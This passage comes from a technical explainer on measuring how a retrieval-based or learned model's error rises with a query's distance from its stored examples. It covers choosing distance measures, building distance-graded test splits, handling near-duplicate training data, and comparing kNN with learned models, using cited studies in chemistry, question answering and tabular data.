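ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

If four queries rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by distance and 1, 3, 2, 4 by error, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Even an excellent measure will score below 1 on real data, because some distant queries get good answers by luck.

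Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) compared eight kinds of measure in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, using seven regression models and five datasets on subjects such as house prices and wine quality. For each measure, they sorted the test items from lowest to highest and calculated a running average of the error down the list. Coverage is the share of items they could include before that average passed a fixed limit.

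| Measure | Average coverage | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of an ensemble's predictions | 62% | 48–75% |
| Distance from the centre of the data (leverage) | 48% | 27–68% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest example | 46% | 30–72% |
| Mean distance to the five nearest | 46% | 33–69% |
| Distance to the nearest example | 25% | 9–34% |
| Cosine distance to the five nearest | 23% | 5–62% |
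| Length of the average difference | 10% | 1–31% |

Ensemble spread, a confidence measure, is the standard deviation of the predictions from several copies of a model, each trained on a different random sample of the data. It performed best overall, with the highest coverage on three of the five datasets. Leverage beat it on Californian house prices, and three other measures beat it on Boston house prices. Cosine distance came second on building energy use but covered only 5% of the Californian data.

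Ensemble spread also came first on a second criterion, which adds up how far the error departs from its average along the ranking. That criterion is less convincing because it ignores whether the error is above or below average, so a measure that ranked the items backwards could also score well.

Ensemble spread can fail on inputs far from the training data, and the ordinary 7:3 split that Khurshid and colleagues used probably left few such inputs in the test set. In the earlier example, the stored points lie on y = x. If several copies of a nearest-neighbour predictor each hold a random part of those points, they all return about 1 at x = 3, while copies of a fitted line all return 3. The spread is close to zero in both cases, yet either answer could be wrong by 2. Hirschfeld and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty on molecules from outside the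 training population. A developer who expects queries far from the training data therefore needs to measure distance as well as ensemble spread.

Toney and colleagues ran a similar comparison with neural networks that predict molecular properties. They ranked test molecules by distance to the nearest training molecule and measured the error on the closest fraction. Among the fingerprints, selecting molecules with their spatial one reduced the error most on five of seven tasks, although the order changed somewhat when they kept only the molecules that every method could represent. Distance in the network's internal representation worked better than any fingerprint, but a fingerprint can indicate where a model is likely to be inaccurate before any training.

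Local density has also been tested this way. Schultz and colleagues found that low density generally went with large errors and unreliable uncertainty estimates. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied their method to a search for new materials and found the same pattern.

Hirschfeld and colleagues compared many measures, including Tanimoto distance and ensembles, on five sets of molecules, and none ranked the errors well on every set. For one network that estimated its own error, the correlation between estimated and actual errors was about 0.65 on one set but only 0.1 on measurements of lipophilicity, which is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. On the lipophilicity set, the quarter of predictions that the network rated most certain had a larger error than the whole test set. Hirschfeld and colleagues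 point out that the lipophilicity measurements are noisy and cover a narrow range. A weak correlation can therefore come from noisy data rather than a bad measure.

### Activity cliffs

Distance also fails to predict error when the store holds many examples that are close to the input but have different answers. Chemists call two molecules an activity cliff if they have similar structures but very different effects on a biological target. *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?* describes extreme cases in which changing a single atom makes a molecule bind a thousand times more or less strongly.

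Activity cliffs, pairs of similar molecules with very different potency, are common in drug research. In *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) examined over 35,000 molecules and 30 targets. They counted a pair as a cliff if the molecules were more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures and differed at least tenfold in potency. Depending on the target, 7% to 52% of the molecules belonged to at least one such pair. All 24 prediction methods they tested performed poorly on these molecules. They had expected kNN in particular to do so because it works directly on similarity.

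Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, built test sets in which many molecules have a cliff partner in the training data. For lipophilicity, five models had errors 1.4 to 1.8 times as large on the quarter of test molecules with the most severe cliffs as on the quarter with the mildest. Similarity to the nearest training molecule hardly tracked error, with a Spearman correlation between −0.01 and −0.11, where −1 would be perfect. The correlation would probably be stronger on an ordinary test set with fewer cliffs.

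The severity score requires the test molecule's true value, so a system cannot compute it for a new query. The system can instead check whether the retrieved neighbours disagree, since disagreement suggests that answers change abruptly nearby. But this check misses cases where the neighbours all agree on an answer that is wrong for the query.

### Similar demonstrations that do not help

A distance measure may find the right kind of example but not the most helpful one. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that controls a simulated robot in tasks such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. At each step, the model retrieves the four frames from recorded demonstrations whose image embeddings are closest to that of the current camera view. It uses these frames and their recorded actions to choose its next action.

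Each task had 20 demonstrations. To measure how much each one helped, Li and colleagues drew 60 random sets of five and let the robot attempt the task ten times with each set. They then used regression to estimate how much including each demonstration raised the success rate. They compared several ways of choosing five demonstrations on 40 new starting positions in each of 19 tasks, for a total of 760 attempts per method. The robot succeeded in 66.4% of attempts with the five most helpful demonstrations, 55.7% with the five most similar to the starting scene, 55.5% with a random five, and 43.8% with the five least helpful.

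Li and colleagues found an average Spearman correlation of only 0.10 between a demonstration set's similarity to the test scenes and its success rate, across the seven tasks where they analysed this. They also trained a predictor on nine features of each demonstration, including its distance to the query, its length and the size of its movements. On tasks it had not seen, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.059 with measured helpfulness. On the same seven tasks, the sets it chose succeeded in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 65.7% for sets chosen by similarity and 77.5% for sets chosen by measured helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically clear.

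The low correlations partly reflect noise. When Li and colleagues estimated helpfulness separately from two halves of the starting positions, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.14, so no predictor could have matched them closely. The success rates are stronger evidence because they average over hundreds of attempts. Still, they come from one model in simulation, on tasks it could do some of the time. In the seven tasks where Li and colleagues varied the size of the sets, the advantage over similarity disappeared when the sets had ten demonstrations instead of five.

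Similarity did distinguish tasks that looked different. When Li and colleagues mixed the demonstrations of two such tasks, the five nearest demonstrations all came from the right task in every scene. When two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, about half of the five came from the right task, as expected by chance. Using the right task matters because replacing a task's demonstrations with those of another cut success from 87.9% to 1.7% on the tasks used to train the model to work with demonstrations. An image embedding can therefore be good enough to reject the wrong task but too coarse to choose among demonstrations of the right one.

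### Picking a measure and rejecting a bad one

A developer can choose a measure in six steps:

1. List a few candidates that fit how the system uses its neighbours. Include the distance that the system already computes for retrieval, since it costs nothing extra, and a confidence measure if the system allows one.
2. Collect held-out queries with known answers, including some as far from the store as those expected in use. Zheng and colleagues warn that a fitted relation between distance and performance becomes less reliable beyond the largest distance in the labelled data. For yes-or-no answers, they require at least 30 items in each distance group, with at least 8 of the rarer answer.
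3. Run the complete system on these queries, then compute the error in each distance group and the rank correlation for each candidate. Shuffle the distances many times and recompute the correlation to see how large a value can arise by chance.
4. Repeat the comparison within each type of query. A measure may correlate with error overall only because it separates easy types from hard ones.
5. Choose the measure on one part of the held-out data and confirm it on another, because the best of many candidates will look better than it is. Li and colleagues withdrew six interim conclusions after further measurements, most of them trends seen in only three tasks per condition.
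6. Reject a measure if error does not rise with it on the second part, or if it lowers error only by excluding most queries. *Skin Doctor*, which predicts whether chemicals cause skin allergies, required an average Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.75 to the five nearest training compounds. This raised one model's score from 0.41 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but kept only 28% of the test compounds.

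If every candidate measure fails, the held-out errors can help show why. Large errors among close neighbours suggest that the representation omits something important, such as the shape of a molecule or the goal of a task. If repeated measurements of the same item also disagree, much of the error is noise, which no measure of distance can predict from the input alone.

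## Building a test graded by distance

To see how quickly a system loses accuracy as queries get farther from its stored examples, a developer needs test queries at many distances. Developers usually make a test set by splitting their data at random, which gives plenty of near queries and very few far ones.

### Relatives on both sides of the split

In a random split, the developer sets aside some of the items, say a fifth, as test queries and puts the rest in the store. If the data consists of groups of closely related items, nearly every test query has a related item in the store. Suppose the bank's files include three branches of one café chain. If one branch lands in the test set, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the others is in the store. For a chain of ten branches, the chance is above 99.999%.

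Data in biology and chemistry are full of such groups, because proteins descend from common ancestors and chemists make many variants of a promising molecule. In *ReLaG*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data of this kind, with 15,000 short protein chains in 1,000 families. They used a second, independent set to represent production, the queries a model receives in use. After a random split, 98.4% of the test chains lay close to a training chain. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the true values on the test set, but only 0.74 in production. When Lavertu and colleagues kept each family on one side of the split, the two correlations differed by less than 0.01 on average. On real proteins and molecules, random splits left about 80% of test items close to a training item.

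A random test set contains some far queries, but too few to affect the average error much. In *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that predict how strongly molecules inhibit a protein called EGFR. Only 16 of the 873 randomly chosen test molecules had a similarity below one third to the nearest training molecule. The best model had an average error of 0.60 on the whole test set and 1.30 on those 16. The predictions are base-10 logarithms, so these errors mean being wrong by factors of about 4 and 20. Doubling the error on the 16 molecules would have raised the overall average only to about 0.62.

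A random split gives a good estimate of reliability for queries from the same mix as the store, but queries from elsewhere can be much farther from the stored examples. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a paper on models trained to make decisions, measured how many words each question shared with the nearest training question, giving rarer words more weight. The median similarity was 0.555 for held-out questions from the training collection and 0.240 for questions from a separate benchmark. The difference is partly because questions in the training collection often repeat the same background text.

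### Choosing a split

The easiest option is to sort the items in an existing test set into groups by what each shares with the store. One group might hold questions that also appear in the store, and another might hold questions whose answers don't appear there. This requires no retraining, but it works only if the test set already contains enough items far from the stored examples.

A disjoint split keeps each group entirely on one side. If the groups, such as protein families, are not labeled in the data, the developer has to find them. Lavertu and colleagues link every pair of items closer than some threshold, look for sets of items with more links among them than chance would produce, and assign each set to one side of the split. They try many thresholds and keep the one at which groups of production queries are about as far from the training groups as the training groups are from one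 another. This does not require knowing the answers to the production queries.

Sometimes no threshold makes the training and test sets comparable. Lavertu and colleagues found this with data from a public contest to predict which molecules bind to certain proteins. All the training molecules had a particular chemical core that was missing from one part of the test set, and none of the roughly 2,000 teams did better than random guessing on that part.

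Disjoint groups can still be close to each other. On real molecules, the method of Lavertu and colleagues left 23% of test items within the threshold distance of a training item, because unrelated molecules can look alike by chance. Another method, Hestia, removes this chance similarity too and left none. Lavertu's method is better for predicting performance in production, and Hestia is better for measuring performance on far queries.

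A date split puts older items in the store and tests on newer ones. This imitates real use, but new items often resemble old ones. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a test for AlphaFold3 and three similar programs, which predict how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein. The test used 2,600 structures released after the programs' training data ended, yet 75% of the ligands scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data. Test items in a date split therefore also need to be binned by their distance from the stored items.

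The developer can also remove a region from the store, such as every loan above a certain size, and test on queries from that region. Some arithmetic tests hold out a range of numbers in the same way.

A single split shows performance at only one level of overlap. In *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained and tested each model on a series of splits with less and less overlap. They summarise the results by the area under the curve of performance against decreasing overlap. On the task of predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist rifampicin, the AUROC of a logistic regression fell from above 0.9 to 0.5, which is chance, as overlap decreased. Two neural networks stayed above 0.7. The area for the logistic regression was still 0.86, so a developer who reports the area should show the curve too.

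Retraining a model for every split took between an hour and five days. With a retrieval-based system whose embedding is fixed, the developer only has to change the store.

### Drawing the error–distance curve

The developer next computes each test query's distance to the store, sorts the queries into bins and runs the system. The error in each bin, plotted against distance, gives the error–distance curve. Either of two numbers can summarise it:

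near–far gap = error in the farthest bin − error in the nearest bin

slope = rise in error per unit of distance, from a line fitted to the bins

The gap and the slope should both be reported alongside the pooled score, which is the average over all test queries. The gap is easier to explain, while the slope uses every bin but can mislead if the error stays flat and then jumps.

Zhang and colleagues designed a split that fills the bins about equally. Checking every possible split would take too long, because moving one molecule into the test set changes how close the others are to the training set. Their method lets each molecule belong partly to both sets, adjusts the proportions step by step to even out the bins, and pushes each molecule towards one set. The table shows the results for one model on a second protein, carbonic anhydrase II.

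| Similarity to nearest training molecule | Molecules, random split | Error, random split | Molecules, balanced split | Error, balanced split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | 706 | 0.56 | 329 | 0.62 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 201 | 0.68 | 342 | 0.74 |
| Up to 1/3 | 8 | 0.59 | 244 | 1.05 |
| All | 915 | 0.59 | 915 | 0.78 |

The near–far gap is 0.03 with the random split and 0.43 with the balanced one. If distance is one minus similarity, a line through the midpoints of the balanced bins shows the error rising by about 0.064 for each 0.1 of distance. The model was also trained on different molecules in each split, which may explain part of the difference. But eight molecules are too few to show that distance does not matter.

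Confidence intervals make this kind of weakness visible. Škrinjar and colleagues used the bootstrap, which draws items from a bin at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the bin. They computed the success rate of 1,000 such samples to obtain a 95% interval. For a success rate p on n independent items, a simple formula gives nearly the same interval unless n is small or p is close to 0 or 1:

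95% interval ≈ p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the test, has 76 structures in the farthest bin and 477 in the nearest. If both success rates are near 50%, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±11 percentage points for the farthest bin and ±4.5 for the nearest, so the gap between the bins has to exceed about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

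The formula gives too narrow an interval if some test items are related to each other, because the system tends to get related items all right or all wrong. The largest cluster in the data of Škrinjar and colleagues held 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme with different molecules attached. They repeated the analysis with one structure per cluster and found the same decline. Another option is to bootstrap by resampling whole groups instead of single items.

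If the farthest bin is still too small, the developer can merge it with the next one, use a balanced split or collect more far queries. Merging is easiest but mixes moderately far queries with very far ones.

Making several splits at the same level of overlap also helps. In the tuberculosis experiment, one neural network's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across such splits. Ektefaie and colleagues found that the AUROC tended to be lower when the training and test mutations covered different stretches of the resistance gene, a difference their measure of overlap had not captured.

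### Repeated questions and new answers

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) describes an early test of this kind on systems that answer factual questions. Those systems are now outdated, but the method still applies.

One of the three datasets was Natural Questions, which had been split at random into about 79,000 training and 3,610 test questions. A program checked whether each test answer also occurred among the training answers. Repeated questions were harder to find because the wording could differ, so for each of 1,000 test questions, people looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that had the same meaning. On a sample that two people marked, they agreed 93% of the time.

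About 32.5% of the test questions repeated a training question. Another 31.1% were new but had an answer that occurred in training, and 36.4% had a new answer. In the study's sample of 100 repeats, 81 differed from the training question by only a word or two.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three systems. The dense nearest-neighbour method finds the training question with the closest embedding and returns its answer. RAG is the original Wikipedia-based system, and T5-11B is a learned model with 11 billion parameters. The last two columns give pooled scores, one for the benchmark's own mix of questions and one for a mix of 5% repeated questions, 25% new questions with seen answers, and 70% new answers.

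| System | Repeated question | New question, seen answer | New answer | Pooled, benchmark mix | Pooled, 5/25/70 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense nearest neighbour | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 25 | 5 |
| RAG | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 43 | 30 |
| T5-11B | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 | 35 | 16 |

The nearest-neighbour method can only score 0.0 on new answers, because it copies stored answers and none of them is right for these questions. Better embeddings would not change that, but they could raise its score of 7.0 on seen answers, where the right answer is stored with a different question.

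The groups reflect distance from the training questions, but only the nearest-neighbour method uses those questions as its reference store. RAG retrieves from Wikipedia, which may contain a passage that answers a question unlike any in training. RAG's fall from 70.7 to 24.8 therefore shows how much it relied on its training questions, but not what happens when Wikipedia lacks the answer.

Each pooled score multiplies the score in a group by that group's share of the questions and adds the results. For RAG on the benchmark's mix, this is:

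0.325 × 70.7 + 0.311 × 34.9 + 0.364 × 24.8 ≈ 43

The published totals are slightly higher, at 26.7 for nearest neighbour, 44.5 for RAG and 36.6 for T5-11B. They cover all 3,610 questions, whereas the share of repeated questions comes from the sample of 1,000.

When most questions have new answers, the nearest-neighbour method loses about four fifths of its pooled score, T5-11B more than half and RAG about a third. The ranking of the systems can also change. If 90% of questions were repeats and the rest were split equally between the other two groups, T5-11B would score 71 and RAG 67. So a help desk that receives the same questions every day could reasonably choose a different system from a research library.

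A developer can reweight distance bins in the same way, using the distances of a sample of recent queries, without needing the correct answers to those queries. This assumes that the system's score within each bin is the same in production as in the test, which may not hold if the far queries in production are farther away or harder.

### When far queries are also harder

Some far queries would be difficult whatever the store contained. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel expected common answers, such as countries, whole numbers and public figures, to be rarer among the questions with new answers. Part of the drop on those questions may therefore come from more obscure facts. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a speech model, reports that removing test questions that also occurred in the training data lowered most systems' scores, probably because the removed questions were about common facts that are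 easy for models. A lower score after removing duplicates is therefore weak evidence that a system had copied its answers.

Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs can affect models differently. *OODBench* (2026) compared nine models that process images and text. The models that lost a lot of accuracy on hard items did not necessarily lose a lot on out-of-distribution items.

One control for difficulty is a reference system that does not depend on the stored examples. Škrinjar and colleagues found that AlphaFold3 and similar programs succeeded less often on structures unlike their training data. They then gave a physics-based program the protein's true shape and the location of the binding site. This program did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the far structures were not inherently harder for physics-based methods. For near structures, copying the ligand's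 position from the most similar training structure succeeded almost as often as AlphaFold3, which suggests that AlphaFold3 relied heavily on similar examples.

However, a decline across many proteins may not appear for every protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) tested AlphaFold3 and two similar programs on a single protein. The programs placed the ligand in the right area in 90% to 92% of cases, and the paper reports that they can accurately predict the positions of ligands unlike those in training. These success rates can't be compared with those from Škrinjar and colleagues, who used a stricter standard than finding the right area.

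People can serve as the reference on tasks they normally do well. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether language models recognise grammatical sentences as the words become rarer, which is a different measure from distance to stored examples. On the grammatical patterns where models had declined, their accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points between common and very rare words. When the comparison included only items on which at least two of three native speakers supported the expected answer, the fall was 4.2 points, more than a third smaller.

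Difficulty ratings are useful even without a reference system. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a language model, each on mathematics problems of one difficulty level. The models' average scores over all five levels were nearly identical, but their scores differed widely on the hardest problems. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues grouped 44,785 problems by their embeddings and trained on 2,000 from the middle of one group. They report that models trained this way struggled to generalise to different kinds of problems. A developer with difficulty ratings can compare near and far queries within each level, so that a change in difficulty is not mistaken for an effect of distance.

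In a retrieval-based system, the developer can control for difficulty more directly by removing a query's close neighbours from the store and running the same query again. The query is no harder than before, so any consistent rise in error comes from the loss of the neighbours. Removing more of them gives a curve of error against distance for the same set of queries. If the embedding or another learned part was trained on the removed examples, the developer should retrain it without them, because it may retain some of their information.

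Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance between two populations into three parts. They first train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Inputs that it cannot place with confidence are common to both populations, and the method gives these the most weight in a "shared" population. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

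1. The error on the shared inputs minus the error on the old population, both with the old answers. This part is large if the new population has more of the familiar cases that were already hard.
2. The error on the shared inputs with the new answers minus the error on them with the old answers. This shows whether the right answers have changed.
3. The error on the new population minus the error on the shared inputs, both with the new answers. This part comes from inputs that were rare or absent before.

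Suppose the bank's system has an error rate of 10% on its old customers and 22% on a new group. On the kinds of firm found in both groups, the rate is 13% with the old outcomes and 15% with the new ones. Of the 12-point rise, 3 points come from hard but familiar firms, 2 from changed outcomes and 7 from unfamiliar firms. Adding more files on unfamiliar firms might reduce the 7 points, but not if those firms are unpredictable for any system. The 7 points may therefore reflect difficulty as well as distance.

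### Near-duplicates that filters miss

A query can look far from the store even though the store contains the same problem in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training items that teach the solution to a test item but may share little of its wording. Standard filters look mainly for matching text, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates the researchers found.

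Similarity tests that rely on shared words can miss paraphrases. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared 110 test questions with 174 training questions and 2,564 subtitle passages. No test question reached a similarity of 0.8 on any of four measures. This is good evidence that the test questions weren't copied, but weaker evidence that they weren't paraphrased. When Spiesberger and colleagues combined a word-overlap limit of 0.8 with a search for long matching phrases, the filter caught less than 0.1% of their duplicates.

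Their own search used an embedding model to find the training items most similar to each test item, then a language model to judge whether each pair was a duplicate. The second step was necessary because between 15% and 40% of pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8 were not duplicates. Checking more matches also found more duplicates. On a set of programming problems, the closest match was a duplicate for 28% of the problems, but 76% had a duplicate among the top 100 matches.

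Removing the affected test items is enough for a plain kNN system with a fixed embedding, because a stored duplicate can influence only the queries that retrieve it. It may not be enough if part of the system is trained on the same data. Spiesberger and colleagues split 250 reasoning questions into two halves and added reworded versions of one half to the training data of three language models. Accuracy on the other half, which had no duplicates in the added data, was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training without the reworded questions. The developer should remove the duplicates from the training data, or also test on a related benchmark that has no duplicates there.

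If users often repeat earlier questions, the developer can keep duplicates in the test as a separate group and weight that group by how often repeats occur in use.

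## Comparing with a learned model on the same inputs

An error–distance curve shows how much accuracy a retrieval-based system loses on queries far from its stored examples, but not whether a learned model would lose less. The few direct comparisons have mixed results, and some of them use different data for the two systems. People often expect the learned model to lose less because a fitted rule can extrapolate beyond the stored examples, while a copied answer stays the same.

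### What makes the comparison fair

Both systems should have the same examples, one in its reference store and the other in its training set. Suppose the bank compares kNN on its own 500 files with a model that a credit agency trained on millions of firms. The satellite operator is far from the bank's files but may be close to several of the agency's, so the agency's model could be more accurate here without being better at queries far from its training examples. Pretrained models often raise this problem because their developers rarely disclose all their training data.

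The two systems should also answer the same test items. Systems sometimes fail to produce a prediction, and one that skips the hardest items will look more accurate than it is. The developer can avoid this by scoring both systems only on the items that both answered.

For a fair comparison, each system needs a similar amount of tuning. Tuning kNN includes choosing the distance formula, which can matter far more than the choice of k.

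The level of error and its rise with distance are different results, and the developer should report both. The developer can express the rise as the near–far gap or as a share of the near error:

relative rise = near–far gap / near error

Suppose a learned model predicts interest rates with an average error of 0.5 percentage points for firms near the stored examples and 1.0 for firms far from them, while kNN's average errors are 1.5 and 2.25. From near to far, the error rises more in percentage points for kNN (0.75 against 0.5) but more in relative terms for the learned model (100% against 50%). The learned model is more accurate at both distances. A developer could make either system look more robust by choosing which of the two increases to report.

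A flat curve is not always a good sign either, because a program that quotes every firm the same rate may be equally wrong at every distance.

### Larger clusters than any in training

Seppäläinen, Kubečka and colleagues (2025) came close to meeting all these conditions in *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters*. They studied clusters of sulphuric acid and water molecules, from which atmospheric particles grow, and predicted each cluster's binding energy. Accurate quantum-chemical calculations of this energy are slow, so the researchers used a fast, rough calculation and trained models to predict the correction it needed.

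One of the models was kernel ridge regression. It computes a prediction from the similarity s between the query x and every training example:

prediction(x) = α₁ × s(x₁, x) + α₂ × s(x₂, x) + … + αₙ × s(xₙ, x)

Training chooses the weights α₁ to αₙ together so that the sum fits the known answers, with a penalty on large weights. Seppäläinen and colleagues class this method as instance-based, like kNN, because it keeps the training examples, which both methods need at query time. But the weights are fitted and can be negative or large, so a prediction, unlike a kNN average, can fall outside the range of the stored answers. The study therefore compares averaging a few neighbours with fitting one function to all the examples.

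The best kNN model averaged the answers of 12 neighbours and gave nearer ones more weight. It used a distance formula learned from the training data so that clusters with similar answers lay close together.

In the easier test, the researchers held out a random fifth of the clusters. In the harder one, they held out every cluster of four sulphuric acid and five water molecules, the largest in the dataset. Each model was trained on 13,000 examples in both tests. The table gives average errors in kilocalories per mole.

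| Model | Random clusters | Largest clusters | Near–far gap | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Best kNN | 1.19 | 1.63 | 0.44 | 37% |

The error of kNN was about 2.6 times that of kernel regression in both the near and far tests, so the two methods' errors grew by about the same proportion on far inputs. The absolute increase may matter more to a chemist than the proportional one, since the usual target is an error of at most 1 kilocalorie per mole. Kernel regression met that target in both tests, while kNN missed it in both.

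The choice of distance formula had a much larger effect than the move to larger clusters. With Euclidean distance, the error of kNN on random clusters was 3.31, about seven times that of kernel regression, so using that version in the comparison would have made retrieval look far worse. With the learned distance, any k between 5 and 15 gave similar results. The methods still differed in that kernel regression used a separate description of each atom, while the best kNN model used the sum of those descriptions.

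The harder test was also mild, because the largest clusters contain the same two kinds of molecule as the rest. Predicting a correction instead of the full binding energy probably made it milder still. The full binding energy grows with the size of the cluster, and kNN cannot predict a value outside the range of its neighbours' values. Kernel regression added up similarities between pairs of atoms, so its predictions could grow with the cluster. The two methods' results might well have diverged on the full energy of the largest clusters, but the study tested larger clusters only with corrections.

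Giving both methods the same data also ignores the difference in computing time. With 5,000 training examples, kernel regression took 100 times as much processor time to train as the slowest kNN model. On a second dataset of about 250,000 clusters, kNN could use many more examples than was feasible for kernel regression, and its error came close to 1 kilocalorie per mole. A developer with a fixed amount of computing time might therefore compare a kNN model with a large store to a learned model trained on part of that store.

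### Tables that drift over time

Businesses often use old records to make predictions about new customers, whose circumstances gradually change. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) assembled eight industry datasets of this kind in *TabReD*, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They trained models on the oldest rows, chose settings using later rows, and tested on the latest. They tuned nearly all the models by the same procedure and averaged each result over 15 training runs.

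Two of the models use retrieval. TabR passes the nearest training rows through a neural network. ModernNCA learns an embedding and takes a weighted average of the answers of nearby rows. The strongest single model was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives average ranks over the eight datasets (lower is better).

| Model | Uses retrieval | Average rank |
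|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 2.9 |
| Neural network with a special encoding of numbers | No | 3.8 |
| Plain neural network | No | 5.0 |
| ModernNCA | Yes | 5.6 |
| TabR | Yes | 6.0 |

Rubachev and colleagues left the special encoding out of both retrieval models to isolate the effect of retrieval, so the plain network is the fairest comparison. The difference in rank is small, since each model's rank varied by about 2 from one dataset to another. Ranks also don't show how much the errors differ. TabR's error was 12% higher than the plain network's on house prices, 5% lower on weather, and within about 1% of it on cooking times, delivery times and driving times.

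Even so, the result was a setback for retrieval, because both models had clearly beaten tree-based models such as XGBoost on earlier benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that their tables have many more columns, with a median of 261 against 10 to 23 in earlier collections, and some columns are noisy or nearly duplicate others. Such columns can change which rows count as nearest without adding information about the answer. The other is that old rows become less useful for predicting new ones as conditions change.

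A further experiment supports the second explanation. The researchers split the same tables both by time and at random, keeping the sizes equal. With random splits, TabR beat the plain network on cooking times and insurance, and it beat XGBoost on weather. Both kinds of split had the same columns, so noisy columns alone cannot explain the change in TabR's results. Drift also harmed XGBoost, whose lead over the neural networks shrank on most of the datasets when the test rows came from a later period.

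Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that part of the problem was how TabReD used the most recent rows. TabReD used them only for validation, that is, to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. TabR and ModernNCA retrieve only from the training rows, so their stored examples ended well before the test period began.

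Cai and Ye kept the test period and all the earlier data the same, but divided the earlier data at random between training and validation. All 11 models they compared improved on average. They report that the retrieval-based models gained most. This holds for an average designed to limit the influence of extreme results, but not for the plain average over the eight datasets, in which the ordinary neural network gained 4.3%, the retrieval-based ModernNCA and TabR gained 2.5% and 2.0%, and XGBoost gained 1.8%.

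In another experiment, Cai and Ye moved the training rows closer to the test period and kept the validation and test rows fixed, so that only the age of the training rows changed. ModernNCA improved by 2.19%, compared with an average of 1.62% across ModernNCA and two models without retrieval. Recent examples seem to help retrieval-based models somewhat more, but the experiment included only one such model.

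Random splitting made the results vary much more from one training run to the next. Cai and Ye propose training on the latest rows and validating on the oldest, which gave almost the same average gain with much less variation. Under this scheme, TabR ranked about level with the plain network, ModernNCA ranked well ahead of it, and XGBoost stayed ahead of all three. At least some of retrieval's disadvantage in TabReD therefore came from an outdated store.

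An operator can add new rows to a store as soon as their answers arrive, but a learned model needs more training to use them. Cai and Ye retrained every model, so their results do not show how much accuracy the new rows would add without retraining. Splitting the data by date also does not measure distance, since later rows can closely resemble stored ones.

### Rare and common protein families

Predicting binding is a harder test. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) examined models that predict how strongly a ligand binds to a protein. These included Nesso-1, a learned model that Valence Labs released in 2026, and Boltz-2, which also predicts the ligand's position.

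The measure of distance is a count. The researchers grouped proteins into families with similar sequences and counted how many structures of each family, including the test item itself, appear in PDBbind, a public collection. They then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength for rare, intermediate and common families. A single number summarises the result:

gap = correlation for families with 301 or more structures − correlation for families with one structure

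Common families have a wider range of binding strengths, which tends to raise their correlations. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues therefore included only items whose binding strength fell within a fixed window. The table gives the correlations.

| Structures in the family | 1 | 2–5 | 6–20 | 21–80 | 81–300 | 301+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | 0.105 | 0.225 | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.437 | 0.551 |
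| Boltz-2 | −0.030 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.420 | 0.371 | 0.585 |
| Random forest | 0.259 | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| Ligand-kNN | 0.215 | 0.223 | 0.192 | 0.236 | 0.174 | 0.180 |
| Molecular weight | −0.032 | 0.009 | −0.101 | 0.107 | 0.070 | −0.010 |

The gap for Nesso-1 is 0.446. Its predictions are moderately good for the most common families and close to useless for the rarest. Boltz-2 has a larger gap, but it is much less certain because it comes from far fewer items. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, and ligand-kNN, which uses the most similar ligands and ignores the protein, are roughly flat from common to rare families. Molecular weight is also roughly flat, but only because it is almost uncorrelated with binding strength within the window.

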